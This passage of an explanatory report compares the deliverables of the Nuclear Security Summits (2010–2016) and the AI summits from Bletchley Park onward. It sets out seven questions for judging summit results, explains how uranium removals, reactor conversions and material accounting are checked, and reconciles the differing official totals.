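# What nuclear security summits and AI summits can show as results, and how to check them

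## The two summit series and seven questions to ask of any summit result

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders, held between 2010 and 2016, on how to keep the ingredients of nuclear bombs away from terrorists. The AI summits began in the United Kingdom in 2023, and governments, AI companies and researchers use them to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and, increasingly, its uses. Both series produce promises rather than laws, and both end with deliverables, which are specific results that a summit or one of its participants promises or announces. The nuclear summits' results included the removal of uranium from named countries, while the AI summits' results are mostly published documents, new government bodies and arrangements for testing. Some of that contrast may come from what the two series achieved and some from how easily outsiders can see it,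 so telling these explanations apart requires applying the same test to both series.

### Bomb material and the fear of theft

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and enrichment raises that share. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. Weapons generally need around 90%, according to *Commonly Used Terms*, the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit's glossary for reporters. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20%, which makes it impractical for a bomb, and most power stations run on fuel at 5% or below. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactors. Once chemically extracted from used fuel, it is called separated plutonium and needs no enrichment.

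Theft matters because a group that steals HEU doesn't have to enrich uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to making weapons uranium, because uranium's isotopes are so alike that separating them is difficult and expensive. HEU is also found outside military stores, since some civilian research reactors use it as fuel. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) uses "reactor conversion" to mean changing a reactor's fuel, preferably to LEU. A converted site no longer needs bomb-usable material.

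The nuclear security summits grew out of a speech President Obama gave in Prague soon after taking office. In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, Obama (2009) called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security" and announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, starting with a global summit. A year later, in *Remarks at the Opening Session of the Nuclear Security Summit*, Obama (2010) told leaders that an apple-sized lump of plutonium could kill or injure hundreds of thousands of people, and that dozens of nations had material that could be stolen.

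Leaders and delegates from 47 countries attended that first summit, in Washington on April 12–13, 2010. The second took place in Seoul on March 26–27, 2012, with 53 countries, and the same 53 met in The Hague on March 24–25, 2014. Russia stayed away from the last summit, in Washington on March 31 and April 1, 2016. The summits focused on civilian material throughout and did not address the security of military stocks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

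The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, also attended. Its role in nuclear security is mostly advisory. It publishes guidance and, when a country asks, sends experts to review how that country protects its nuclear sites.

### How the nuclear summits collected promises

Each summit produced a communiqué, a joint statement that every participant had to accept. Senior officials known as sherpas negotiated it, starting sixteen months ahead for The Hague. The need for unanimity weakened the wording. In the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), the leaders encouraged reactor conversion only "where technically and economically feasible". The White House's longer *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* was a "political commitment" that states would carry out "on a voluntary basis".

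The more specific promises came from countries acting alone or in groups. A house gift was a pledge by one country. Norway, for example, offered the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years. Counts of the house gifts brought to the first summit range from 60 to just over 70. The summit's glossary defines a house gift as a national "commitment or accomplishment", so a government could also present work it had already finished, which complicates any claim that the summit caused the result.

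From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called gift baskets, which needed no consensus. An official told the Arms Control Association that these let countries "go beyond the least common denominator". Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) explain in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that any participant could start a gift basket, that there were no criteria for what it should accomplish, and that the only real requirement was support from other countries. Some gift baskets committed their signatories to specific technical projects on reactor fuel, while others described work already under way in other forums. One from 2014, on meeting the intent of IAEA security recommendations, later became an IAEA circular that any state may join, so it continued after the summits ended.

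Reporting was a weak point. Before the Seoul summit, officials proposed a common template for national progress reports, but countries rejected it, and several resisted having to report on non-binding pledges at all. More than 90% of participants still submitted voluntary reports in 2012 and 2014, but each government chose what to include. Cann and colleagues argue that the real pressure came from the schedule of summits, because leaders did not want to arrive at the next one looking weak on security; that pressure ended with the last summit.

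Treaties gave the process a firmer kind of result. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification expresses willingness to continue, but it consents to be bound only when it ratifies. To ratify a multilateral treaty, a government normally deposits a formal document with a depositary, the body that keeps the treaty's records, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* sets out. The most important treaty for the summits was the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material with its 2005 Amendment (the Amended Convention). The original convention dealt mainly with material in international transit. The Amendment extended the duty of protection to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and it entered into force on May 8, 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

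### The AI summits, one by one

The first AI summit was held on November 1–2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, north of London. Leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called on developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) instead describes a joint commitment to testing before release, which China also signed. The difference matters when checking results, because signing a call for others to act doesn't commit the signatories to anything. Cuéllar then headed the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had helped shape the summit. Two other results were clearer. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI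 models and studies their risks. The summit also launched an international panel of scientists, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to report on the models' capabilities and risks.

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted a smaller summit on May 21–22, 2024. Leaders met by video and ministers met in Seoul. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own institutes, and ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to run such institutes as a network. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

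The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was renamed the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says he was among those surprised by the change of direction. He complains that the organizers had cut almost all discussion of risk, and that participants ended up presenting company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

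In February 2026 India opened the fourth summit, in New Delhi, to some 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by people who took part, describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The summit's declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI, in voluntary and non-binding terms, and this time the United States signed. By then the U.S. government had renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

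The next AI summit will be in Geneva on June 21–22, 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, insists in the column *Parldigi direkt* that the summit must produce results, not just a nice group photo.

Another kind of deliverable is the evaluation agreement, under which a developer lets a government body or an outside group test its models. Because the developer holds the model, how much the tester can learn depends on the terms of access. Other proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a rough sign of which models deserve scrutiny.

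The nuclear summits kept a single aim for six years, while each AI host has changed the subject, and this difference affects every later comparison. A nuclear pledge from 2010 was still a sensible measure of results in 2016. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* summarizes the AI summits' themes as existential risk at Bletchley Park, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Judging New Delhi by Bletchley Park's aims means applying a test that its hosts never set themselves. That may still be the right test for a reader who cares about safety, but anyone who uses it should say so.

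### Outputs, outcomes and effects on risk

At the last nuclear summit, the leaders credited the series with "many tangible, meaningful and lasting improvements" (White House, *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué*, 2016). Tangible, meaningful and lasting are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

It helps to sort summit results into outputs, outcomes, and effects on risk. An output is something produced, such as a published document or a new body. An outcome is a change in what somebody does. An effect on risk is a change in how likely the harm is, or how bad it would be. For example, the opening of a training center for nuclear guards is an output. If guards who trained there begin to check deliveries that they used to wave through, that is an outcome, and if a theft becomes less likely as a result, that is an effect on risk. For AI, the founding of a safety institute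 is an output. If a developer repairs a model because the institute found a fault, that is an outcome. The repair's effect on risk depends on whether the fault would have hurt anyone.

Official summaries tend to group these together. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) includes uranium removed, treaties ratified, training centers launched and "capabilities enhanced" among its "outcomes", and offers them all as concrete evidence of better security. It concludes that terrorists now find it harder than ever to acquire nuclear weapons, but it also acknowledges, near the top, that it is "almost impossible to quantify the likelihood" of a nuclear attack by extremists. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on reasoning about how theft works, since nobody has measured the risk.

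Removing uranium from a building has an unusually direct effect, because nobody can then steal it from there. The overall security gain still depends on how well the new holder guards the material or whether anyone dilutes it. Most other summit deliverables, nuclear or AI, require more steps between output and effect, and each step needs its own evidence.

### The seven questions

The following questions break the judgment into parts that someone can answer separately. Each comes with one result that passes and one that fails.

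| Question | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What changed? | China converted a research reactor from HEU to LEU in March 2016. | In 2010 leaders agreed to "recognize the continuing role of nuclear industry". Nobody had to do anything. |
| 2. From what baseline to what end state? | Ukraine went from four bombs' worth of HEU, by the White House estimate, to none. | Obama's goal of securing all "vulnerable" material came with no list of stocks and no standard for "secure". |
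| 3. By when? | Singapore promised a laboratory for tracing seized nuclear material by 2013. | Leaders in 2010 promised to "work toward acceding" to agreements they had not joined. They gave no date. |
| 4. Who can check, and with what access? | A state ratifies the Amended Convention. Anyone can look it up in the depositary's records. | The U.S. organizers reported security upgrades at 32 buildings and did not name them. |
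| 5. Can anyone undo it? | A plant dilutes HEU into LEU. Reversing that means enriching it all over again. | A government founds a safety institute. The same government can rename it, redirect it or close it. |
| 6. Did the summit cause it? | Bletchley Park launched the scientists' panel, whose interim report came out as the Seoul summit opened. | The conversion of 500 metric tons of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel finished shortly before the 2014 summit, after more than 15 years. |
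| 7. Does it reduce the danger? | Ukraine's HEU had gone before the conflict over Crimea began in 2014. | In 2016, 29 states agreed to attend two cybersecurity workshops. They could attend both and leave every plant as exposed as before. |

Judging a result by how many questions it passes would be a mistake. The workshops do well on most of the list. They are definite, dated events that the summit brought about and that outsiders could confirm. They fail only on the last question, but that question matters most to a reader concerned about nuclear terrorism.

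The fourth question has two parts because a number can be exact and still be impossible for an outsider to check. Nuclear Security Summit 2016 gave such a number, 32 buildings, in its answers to the press. There may be a good reason not to identify the buildings, since a public list of newly protected sites would also show a thief where the material is. In that case, a sound promise needs a checker who has private access and whose verdict others have reason to trust.

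Whether a summit caused a result rarely has a yes or no answer. The Arms Control Association lists the Russian uranium in the table among the accomplishments of the 2014 summit, although the program had been fueling American power stations since long before anyone proposed a summit. Most cases are less clear. Cann and colleagues observe that governments had long planned many of the removals, and that the summits accelerated them and turned them into headline announcements. The White House similarly conceded that it would be an overstatement to credit the summits alone, but said the commitments "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without them. It is therefore more useful to ask how much sooner the result came, or how much more was done, because leaders were about to meet.

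The drafters of a promise can settle most of the first five questions in its text by naming the change, the starting point, the date, the checker and the obstacles to reversal. The sixth and seventh depend on facts outside the text, and people will still be arguing about them afterwards.

### Tangible and important

In 2018, two years after the last nuclear summit, a Nigerian research reactor returned a little over one kilogram of HEU to China, which had originally supplied it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted at the time that the IAEA monitored the transfer. The result was very tangible, since a known amount of material moved between two known places under international monitoring. But the amount was far too small for a bomb, and a thief would have needed the HEU from many such reactors to make one. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount at which it can no longer rule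 out the making of a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The shipment still improved security by leaving Nigeria with no HEU to guard.

A published policy is harder to check. One example is a safety framework in which the developer of one of the world's most capable models promises to hold back any system that fails certain tests. Outsiders can confirm that the text exists, but they can see very little of what happens inside the company when a test goes badly and a release date is near. The policy could prevent far more harm than Nigeria's kilogram could have caused if the company withholds a dangerous model as promised, but it prevents none if the company quietly makes an exception.

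A result is tangible when outsiders can firmly establish that it happened, and important when it substantially reduces the danger. Neither property is evidence of the other. Judges who reward only results they can verify will push summits toward small shipments of nuclear material. If they stop requiring verification because the subject is grave, a company can get credit for a policy it never follows.

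## How uranium removals and reactor conversions are carried out and checked

A shipment of highly enriched uranium (HEU) is one of the most tangible results a summit can show, but very few people see it happen, so everyone else depends on forms, seals and measurements. Most of these follow procedures older than the summits. The United States, Russia and the IAEA began planning in 1999 to return Soviet-supplied reactor fuel to Russia. By May 2009, eleven months before the first summit, they had returned more than 838 kilograms of HEU fuel in 19 shipments. These figures come from the program's manual, the IAEA's *Experience of Shipping Russian-origin Research Reactor Spent Fuel to the Russian Federation* (2009), which also sets out each step of a removal.

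### Removing the uranium

The reactor's operator begins with an inventory. Research reactor fuel comes in assemblies, bundles of rods or plates that a crane can lift in one piece, and each assembly needs a record called a "passport". The operator enters the assembly's factory number, its original enrichment, its original mass of uranium-235 in grams, the dates on which it entered and left the reactor, and an estimate of what it contains now. Spent fuel, meaning fuel that a reactor has already used, is too radioactive to take apart and weigh, so engineers estimate its contents mainly by calculating how much uranium-235 the reactor consumed. They also record their method and its error in the passport. Inspectors can measure fresh fuel directly. Reactor staff and experts from the receiving plant also examine each assembly for corrosion and damage. At this stage the operator, the regulator and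 the receiving plant have the passports, but nothing has been made public.

Governments must then agree on who takes the material. Under a 2004 agreement, Russia accepts fuel that it or the Soviet Union supplied, and the United States pays for removal and reprocessing. In return, the owner must shut its reactor down or convert it to LEU, although it may use up its HEU fuel first. The owner also needs agreements with the United States, Russia and any country on the route. Russian law requires an environmental review and public hearings, and it reserves 30% of the contract price for environmental programs and regional budgets around Mayak, the receiving plant near the Urals. For Uzbekistan, the first country to return spent HEU this way, the process took two years, from January 2004 to January 2006, which is about the interval between two Nuclear Security Summits. Russia held its hearings in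 July 2004, so people living near Mayak could learn of the plan a year and a half before the fuel moved.

Inspectors watch the packing most closely. The fuel goes into casks, steel containers that weigh between 5 and 13 tons when full, and the IAEA keeps the storage pool and the loaded casks under observation around the clock. Its inspectors measure the gamma radiation from each assembly to confirm that it is spent fuel, then seal the casks. The gamma measurement would expose a dummy assembly, but it doesn't show how much uranium the assembly contains, so the announced mass still depends largely on the passport. The radiation outside the cask provides a rough cross-check. In Uzbekistan, technicians measured less than 0.5 millisieverts per hour at the surface, close to the 0.4 they had calculated from the fuel's expected contents.

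A Czech shipment in 2007 shows how the IAEA monitors nuclear material between packing and departure. According to the IAEA's *On the Nuclear Train Leaving Prague*, several inspectors spent almost a month verifying the loading of 16 casks, which then stood in a storage hall until December. A camera photographed the hall at intervals known only to the agency. On the night of departure, an inspector checked that the seals were intact and downloaded the images. These measures preserved what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record showing that the material is still what inspectors last verified. Without that record, they would have had to open the casks and repeat the verification.

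The cargo travels with a waybill that lists the casks, the seals, the number of assemblies in each cask and the estimated grams of uranium-235 and plutonium. The sender, the convoy officer and the receiving plant each sign for it. Few people know the route or the timetable, so the press usually hears of a shipment when it is under way or over. The Czech train, carrying 80 kilograms of spent HEU fuel and 280 kilograms of spent LEU fuel, reached Mayak on December 8.

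Mayak's staff accept the shipment against the waybill and can note any discrepancy on the form. The sending country also notifies the IAEA of the transfer, and Russia separately notifies it of the receipt, so a mismatch would point to a loss on the way. Spent fuel can't be properly re-measured until reprocessing, when the plant dissolves it and chemically separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste.

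Outsiders see much less after this point. The inspectors who seal casks work under IAEA safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections that checks whether states are keeping civilian material out of weapons. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, safeguards on exported material end in the sending country once the recipient state assumes responsibility for it. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia offers the agency a list of facilities, and the agency selects some of them to inspect. The inspectors who watched the casks leave Prague therefore had no automatic right to follow the uranium through Mayak.

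The last step is to store the HEU, which leaves it usable in a bomb, or to dilute it. Dilution, called downblending, means mixing the HEU with uranium that contains much less uranium-235. Suppose a plant has 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% and wants power-station fuel at 4.5%. It needs to add 225 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.7% uranium-235. The HEU contributes 9 kilograms of uranium-235 and the natural uranium about 1.6, which together make up 4.5% of the 235-kilogram mixture. The operator records the weights and enrichments before and after mixing, and an inspector with access can check these records by taking samples.

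### Converting the reactor

The take-back program requires reactors to convert or close, because removing HEU achieves little if the reactor soon needs another load. Conversion is difficult because the fuel maker has to fit much more uranium into the same volume. A kilogram of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains less than a quarter as much uranium-235 as a kilogram at 90%, so keeping the reactor working as before takes more than four times as much uranium. The additional uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, which raises the amount needed slightly further.

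Developers therefore have to qualify a denser fuel, which means proving that it survives in a reactor. They irradiate small test plates in a test reactor, then cut them open in shielded rooms to look for swelling and blisters. Once a fuel passes, each operator that wants it must recalculate how its own reactor will behave, including how it cools and shuts down, and submit the analysis to the national regulator. After the regulator approves the change, the operator replaces the whole core at once or a few assemblies at a time, then tests whether the reactor behaves as calculated. The regulator's license decision is often public. IAEA inspectors can measure the new fuel's enrichment, but most outsiders have only the operator's announcement.

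The old HEU core may remain on site for years. For one group of Soviet-designed assemblies, the IAEA manual gives minimum cooling times of 3.5 to 12 years before transport, depending on enrichment, use and the shielding of the railcar. A reactor can count as converted while its storage pool still holds bomb-usable uranium, so anyone counting conversions should also check where the old core is.

High-performance reactors took longer to convert because their cores must stay small. They supply researchers with very intense neutron beams or produce isotopes, and HEU makes the small core possible. A larger core would hold more uranium but would spread the neutrons out. In 1988 U.S. regulators approved a uranium-silicide fuel with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter, dense enough for many ordinary research reactors, but some of the most demanding reactors need about three times that density.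 The leading candidates for such a fuel are alloys of uranium and molybdenum. Early versions swelled badly in tests, which set the work back by years.

The problem was still unsolved when the summits ended. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016), a digest of national progress reports, lists Germany and the European Union among those still developing high-density fuel. The United States had agreed to supply the EU with HEU until its reactors were converted. France instead promised to close its high-performance reactor Orphée by 2019. China pledged to convert its remaining miniature reactors and to help Ghana and Nigeria with theirs. A tally that counts every reactor equally therefore favors the miniature reactors, each of which holds only about a kilogram of HEU.

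### Balancing the books

Between shipments, inspectors check a site by treating its uranium like money in an account:

**Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines the term as the difference between the real inventory and the recorded inventory. This difference is almost never exactly zero where people handle powders, liquids or scrap, because every measurement has some error. The figures below are invented.

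| | Uranium-235 (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Receipts | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| Shipments | 30.0 | 0.1 |
| Closing stock | 89.6 | 0.3 |
| **Unaccounted** | **0.4** | **0.45** |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.45 kilograms. A gap of 0.4 kilograms is smaller than that and may be due to measurement error alone. If inspectors raise an alarm when the gap exceeds twice the standard error, or 0.9 kilograms, a plant that had lost nothing would set off a false alarm about once in forty periods. A real loss would have to reach roughly 1.6 kilograms before inspectors would detect it 95% of the time.

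A thief who took 0.4 kilograms in every period would usually stay below the alarm. Inspectors can detect this by adding up the gaps from successive periods, though only after the uranium has been taken. After ten periods, the total gap would be about 4 kilograms, which would make the theft obvious because the standard error would have grown only to about 0.6 kilograms. It grows slowly because each period's closing measurement is also the next period's opening measurement, so its error cancels out in the total.

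To judge how serious a gap is, the IAEA compares it with a "significant quantity", its benchmark for the amount of material needed to make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that would explode. For uranium-235 in LEU, which would need further enrichment, the figure is 75 kilograms.

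If the invented plant were a hundred times larger and its measurements no more precise, the standard error would be 45 kilograms, and a full significant quantity of HEU could disappear without setting off the alarm. Large plants therefore need seals, cameras and frequent inspections as well as accounts. Research reactors are much easier to check because their fuel mostly consists of numbered assemblies. Inspectors can count these, as they could count computer chips, and none should be missing.

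### Ukraine, 2010 to 2012

Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council approved the removal of all the country's highly enriched uranium on April 6, 2010, six days before President Yanukovych met Obama at the first summit. In a joint statement with the United States, Ukraine announced its decision to get rid of all its stocks "by the time of the next Nuclear Security Summit", with American technical and financial help, and promised to remove a substantial part by the end of 2010. The two governments sent the statement that June to the IAEA, which published it as *Communication from the Permanent Missions of Ukraine and the United States*.

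Ukraine's pledge to remove all its highly enriched uranium (HEU) by 2012 lacked a published baseline. *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, cites press accounts naming two organizations with HEU, in Kharkiv and Sevastopol. The Kharkiv institute was thought to have up to 75 kilograms at 90% enrichment, and perhaps another 30 to 40 kilograms of less enriched scrap. A third site, an institute in Kyiv, also had HEU.

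The quantities became clear as the material left. The table combines accounts from the White House and the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which ran the American side of the operation.

| Date | Site | HEU removed | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Kyiv | 56 kg, spent | Train |
| Late December 2010 | Kharkiv | 16 kg, fresh | Plane |
| Late December 2010 | Sevastopol | 25 kg, fresh | Plane |
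| Late December 2010 | Kyiv | 10 kg, fresh | Plane |
| By March 2012 | The two remaining sites | 128 kg | Last load by train |

The official total is 234 kilograms in six operations. The rows add up to 235 because NNSA gives a rounded 50 kilograms for the three December flights together. All of it went to Russia. The Moscow Times' *Last Enriched Uranium Rumbles Out of Ukraine* (2012) puts the final load at 19 kilograms of spent HEU in four containers. It came from the Kyiv reactor and was bound for Mayak, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012). If the remaining 109 kilograms or so of the 2012 material came from Kharkiv, that institute gave up about 125 kilograms in all. The outside estimates had suggested up to 115 kilograms, which is reasonably close, but nobody could compare the figures until the uranium had been removed.

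Shipping records can prove what left a country but not that nothing stayed behind. Checking that depends on safeguards. In a country like Ukraine, which has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, the IAEA looks for undeclared stocks as well as checking the declared ones. What happened to the uranium after it reached Russia is less certain. When the White House announced in March 2012 that the removal was complete, it wrote that Russia "will" downblend the highly enriched uranium, so downblending was still only planned at that point.

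In exchange for Ukraine's HEU, the United States supplied replacement LEU and promised Kharkiv a new neutron source for research and medical isotopes, to be fully working by 2014. NNSA flew the LEU to the institutes in Kyiv and Kharkiv before it flew the fresh HEU out. Britain paid part of the cost of the removals.

The timing suggests that the summits made a difference. Ukraine had told the IAEA, in answer to a letter of October 2000, that it was interested in sending fuel back, but it had not done so by May 2009. After the presidents set a date, the removal took less than two years, and the last train crossed the border on March 25, 2012, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The summits did not create the means of removal, however, since the take-back program already existed and the Kyiv reactor had switched to LEU before 2010.

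Official estimates of how many bombs such stocks could make should be treated with some caution. In December 2010, NNSA described its running total for all countries, 3,085 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, as enough for more than 120 weapons, or at most 26 kilograms each. Its program director called Ukraine's last 19 kilograms enough for one. If the White House's estimate of four bombs' worth covered all 234 kilograms, that is almost 60 kilograms per bomb. Differences in enrichment may explain part of this, but a drafter who wants a checkable number should ask for kilograms and enrichment.

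### Argentina's last four kilograms

Argentina could not send all of its HEU abroad. It stopped using HEU to make medical isotopes in 2002 and converted its last reactor in 2008, and more than 40 kilograms left the country. Most of that went to the United States between 2001 and 2007, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Elimination of all HEU in Argentina* (2016). The White House said the United States could not accept the remaining 4 kilograms or so because of their "form and composition". The two governments downblended this material and disposed of it in Argentina, then announced the result at the 2016 summit.

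Argentina's result was physically better than Ukraine's, because the announcement reported the dilution as finished rather than planned, but it is harder for an outsider to confirm. A shipment abroad involves a waybill, a receiving plant and a second government with its own reasons to count what arrives. Argentina's material didn't cross a border, and the only public accounts come from the two governments that did the work. The White House fact sheet gives no date, site or final enrichment for the downblending. The IAEA should have the accounts, because all of Argentina's nuclear material is subject to safeguards, but it doesn't publish them at that level of detail.

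The White House explained that "free of HEU" in the announcement means a country has no more than 1 kilogram. It applied a similar limit to Indonesia, which was also downblending leftovers from isotope production. The limit is sensible, since a kilogram is a small fraction of a significant quantity and laboratories keep small samples. But the promise itself should state the limit, because 4 kilograms is only a few times more than a country can keep and still be called free of HEU.

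### Iran and the limits of measurement

All these methods work only if inspectors can reach the uranium. Iran is a case where they can't, but the summits did not address it. Iran did not attend, and the summits dealt with theft by terrorists, whereas the dispute with Iran is about whether its government is keeping its safeguards agreement.

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This uranium is as measurable as Ukraine's was, but the IAEA has not had access to the bombed sites since, so it has not been able to measure the closing stock it needs to complete the material balance.

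Diplomacy has not changed that so far. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that a deal with Iran gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said the same week that there were no plans to let them in (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In October Grossi told the council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

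By November 2026, inspectors had recently visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency reported on November 13 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This means the agency lacks the evidence to rule out that Iran moved uranium to a weapons program, but it isn't accusing Iran of doing so. Even if inspectors returned, they would have to find and measure the stock again, and a shortfall might mean either diversion or uranium buried under rubble.

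At the IAEA board's meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran blames the inspectors' absence on the attacks and the threat of more. It argues that the United States, as a board member, would learn what the inspectors found, and that nobody can guarantee it wouldn't use the information to choose targets.

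## How to count what the Nuclear Security Summits delivered

The Nuclear Security Summits had no common reporting system. Inspectors can follow a single shipment of uranium closely, but nobody was responsible for adding the shipments up. The totals come mainly from the White House, the summit's own website, and Cann and colleagues, who reviewed the series for two Washington organizations in March 2016. Some of these totals differ by a factor of two. Most of the gaps have ordinary causes, such as different start dates or different rules about what to include, and the totals are still usable if the reader knows how each was counted.

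### The main totals

Cann and colleagues set the clearest time limits, counting only what participants did between the first summit in April 2010 and January 2016. Most of their information came from governments' voluntary progress reports. In mid-2015 they also sent each country's draft entry to its embassy in Washington to confirm or expand. The U.S. organizers posted larger figures on the Nuclear Security Summit website without giving a starting date. Obama announced a still larger figure as the last summit closed, as Davenport (2016) recorded in *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone*.

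| Result | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU and separated plutonium removed or eliminated | More than 1,500 kg | April 2010 to January 2016 | Cann and colleagues |
| | More than 3.2 metric tons | No start date; before the 2016 summit | Nuclear Security Summit website |
| | More than 3.8 tons | The six years of summits, to April 1, 2016 | Obama, in Davenport |
| Countries holding such material | From 32 to 24 | 2010 to end of 2015 | Cann and colleagues |
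| | From 32 to 22 | April 2010 to April 2016 | Davenport |
| Reactors and isotope facilities converted or shut | 24 in 15 countries | No start date; before the 2016 summit | Nuclear Security Summit website |
| Summit participants that ratified the Amended Convention | 26, after 18 earlier | April 2010 to January 2016 | Cann and colleagues |
| Summit participants that ratified the nuclear terrorism convention | 17 | April 2010 to January 2016 | Cann and colleagues |

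The nuclear terrorism convention (formally the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism) is a 2005 United Nations treaty that requires its members to make such acts crimes.

The reactor figure includes both plants that operators converted to LEU and plants they closed. In 2014 the White House gave the same total of 24, but in 14 countries, and called all of them reactors. The website's 15 countries don't include Mexico or Vietnam, although the Arms Control Association credits both with converting reactors by the time of the Seoul summit. The organizers may have used a different date or a stricter definition of a finished conversion, but an outsider can't tell because the website names countries and not plants.

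### Kilograms and countries

One shipment explains the gap between the two official weights. Two days before the last summit, the White House said that enough material for 130 weapons had been removed. Afterwards, it raised the figure to more than 150. In between, it changed its description of a shipment from Japan's Fast Critical Assembly, a research reactor, from "on track" to complete. The shipment contained more than 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. Both official totals work out at about 25 kilograms per weapon, so 500 kilograms is enough for about 20 weapons.

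The figure of 1,500 kilograms is harder to reconcile with either. Cann and colleagues stopped counting before the Japanese announcement, but adding Japan would bring their total only to about 2,000 kilograms. Two years earlier, the White House had already claimed nearly 3,000 kilograms from 27 countries. Each total in the table is a minimum, so they can all be true, but they give little indication of how much uranium moved.

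The most likely cause is a difference in coverage. Cann and colleagues depended on what governments chose to report, and they credit the United States with helping to remove 400 kilograms of HEU from ten countries. The White House's figure for American help between 2010 and early 2014 is more than 2,400 kilograms. That figure includes plutonium and material whose disposal the United States only confirmed, which would include uranium that another country diluted at home. Outsiders can't match the entries in the two counts without an itemized list.

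Running totals that began before the summits can also mislead readers. NNSA's total of 3,085 kilograms, published in December 2010, only eight months after the first summit, is larger than the White House's figure for American help over those months and the following years combined. At least several hundred kilograms of NNSA's total must therefore have moved before the first summit.

Counts of the countries that gave up their material range from eight to fifteen. The fall from 32 countries to 24 gives eight, but Cann and colleagues also write that twelve countries became free of HEU in the same period, and the summit website lists twelve. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, counts fifteen that eliminated their civilian stocks.

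The baseline of 32 may be part of the problem. It matches the number of countries ranked in the first edition of a nuclear security index published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit (Security Magazine, *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security*, 2012). That edition came out in January 2012, almost two years after the first summit. The index's main ranking now covers countries with at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material (NTI, *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment*).

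By January 2014 the index had shrunk to 25 countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* names the seven that had dropped out, six of which are also among the twelve on the summit website's list. The website's other six are Chile, Libya, Romania, Serbia, South Korea and Turkey, which had apparently stopped qualifying for the ranking, or never qualified, before the first edition appeared. Later writers therefore seem to have used the 2012 count of 32 for 2010. If so, a reader who subtracts 24 from 32 misses any country that removed its HEU in the first 21 months of the summit process.

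### Pledges kept

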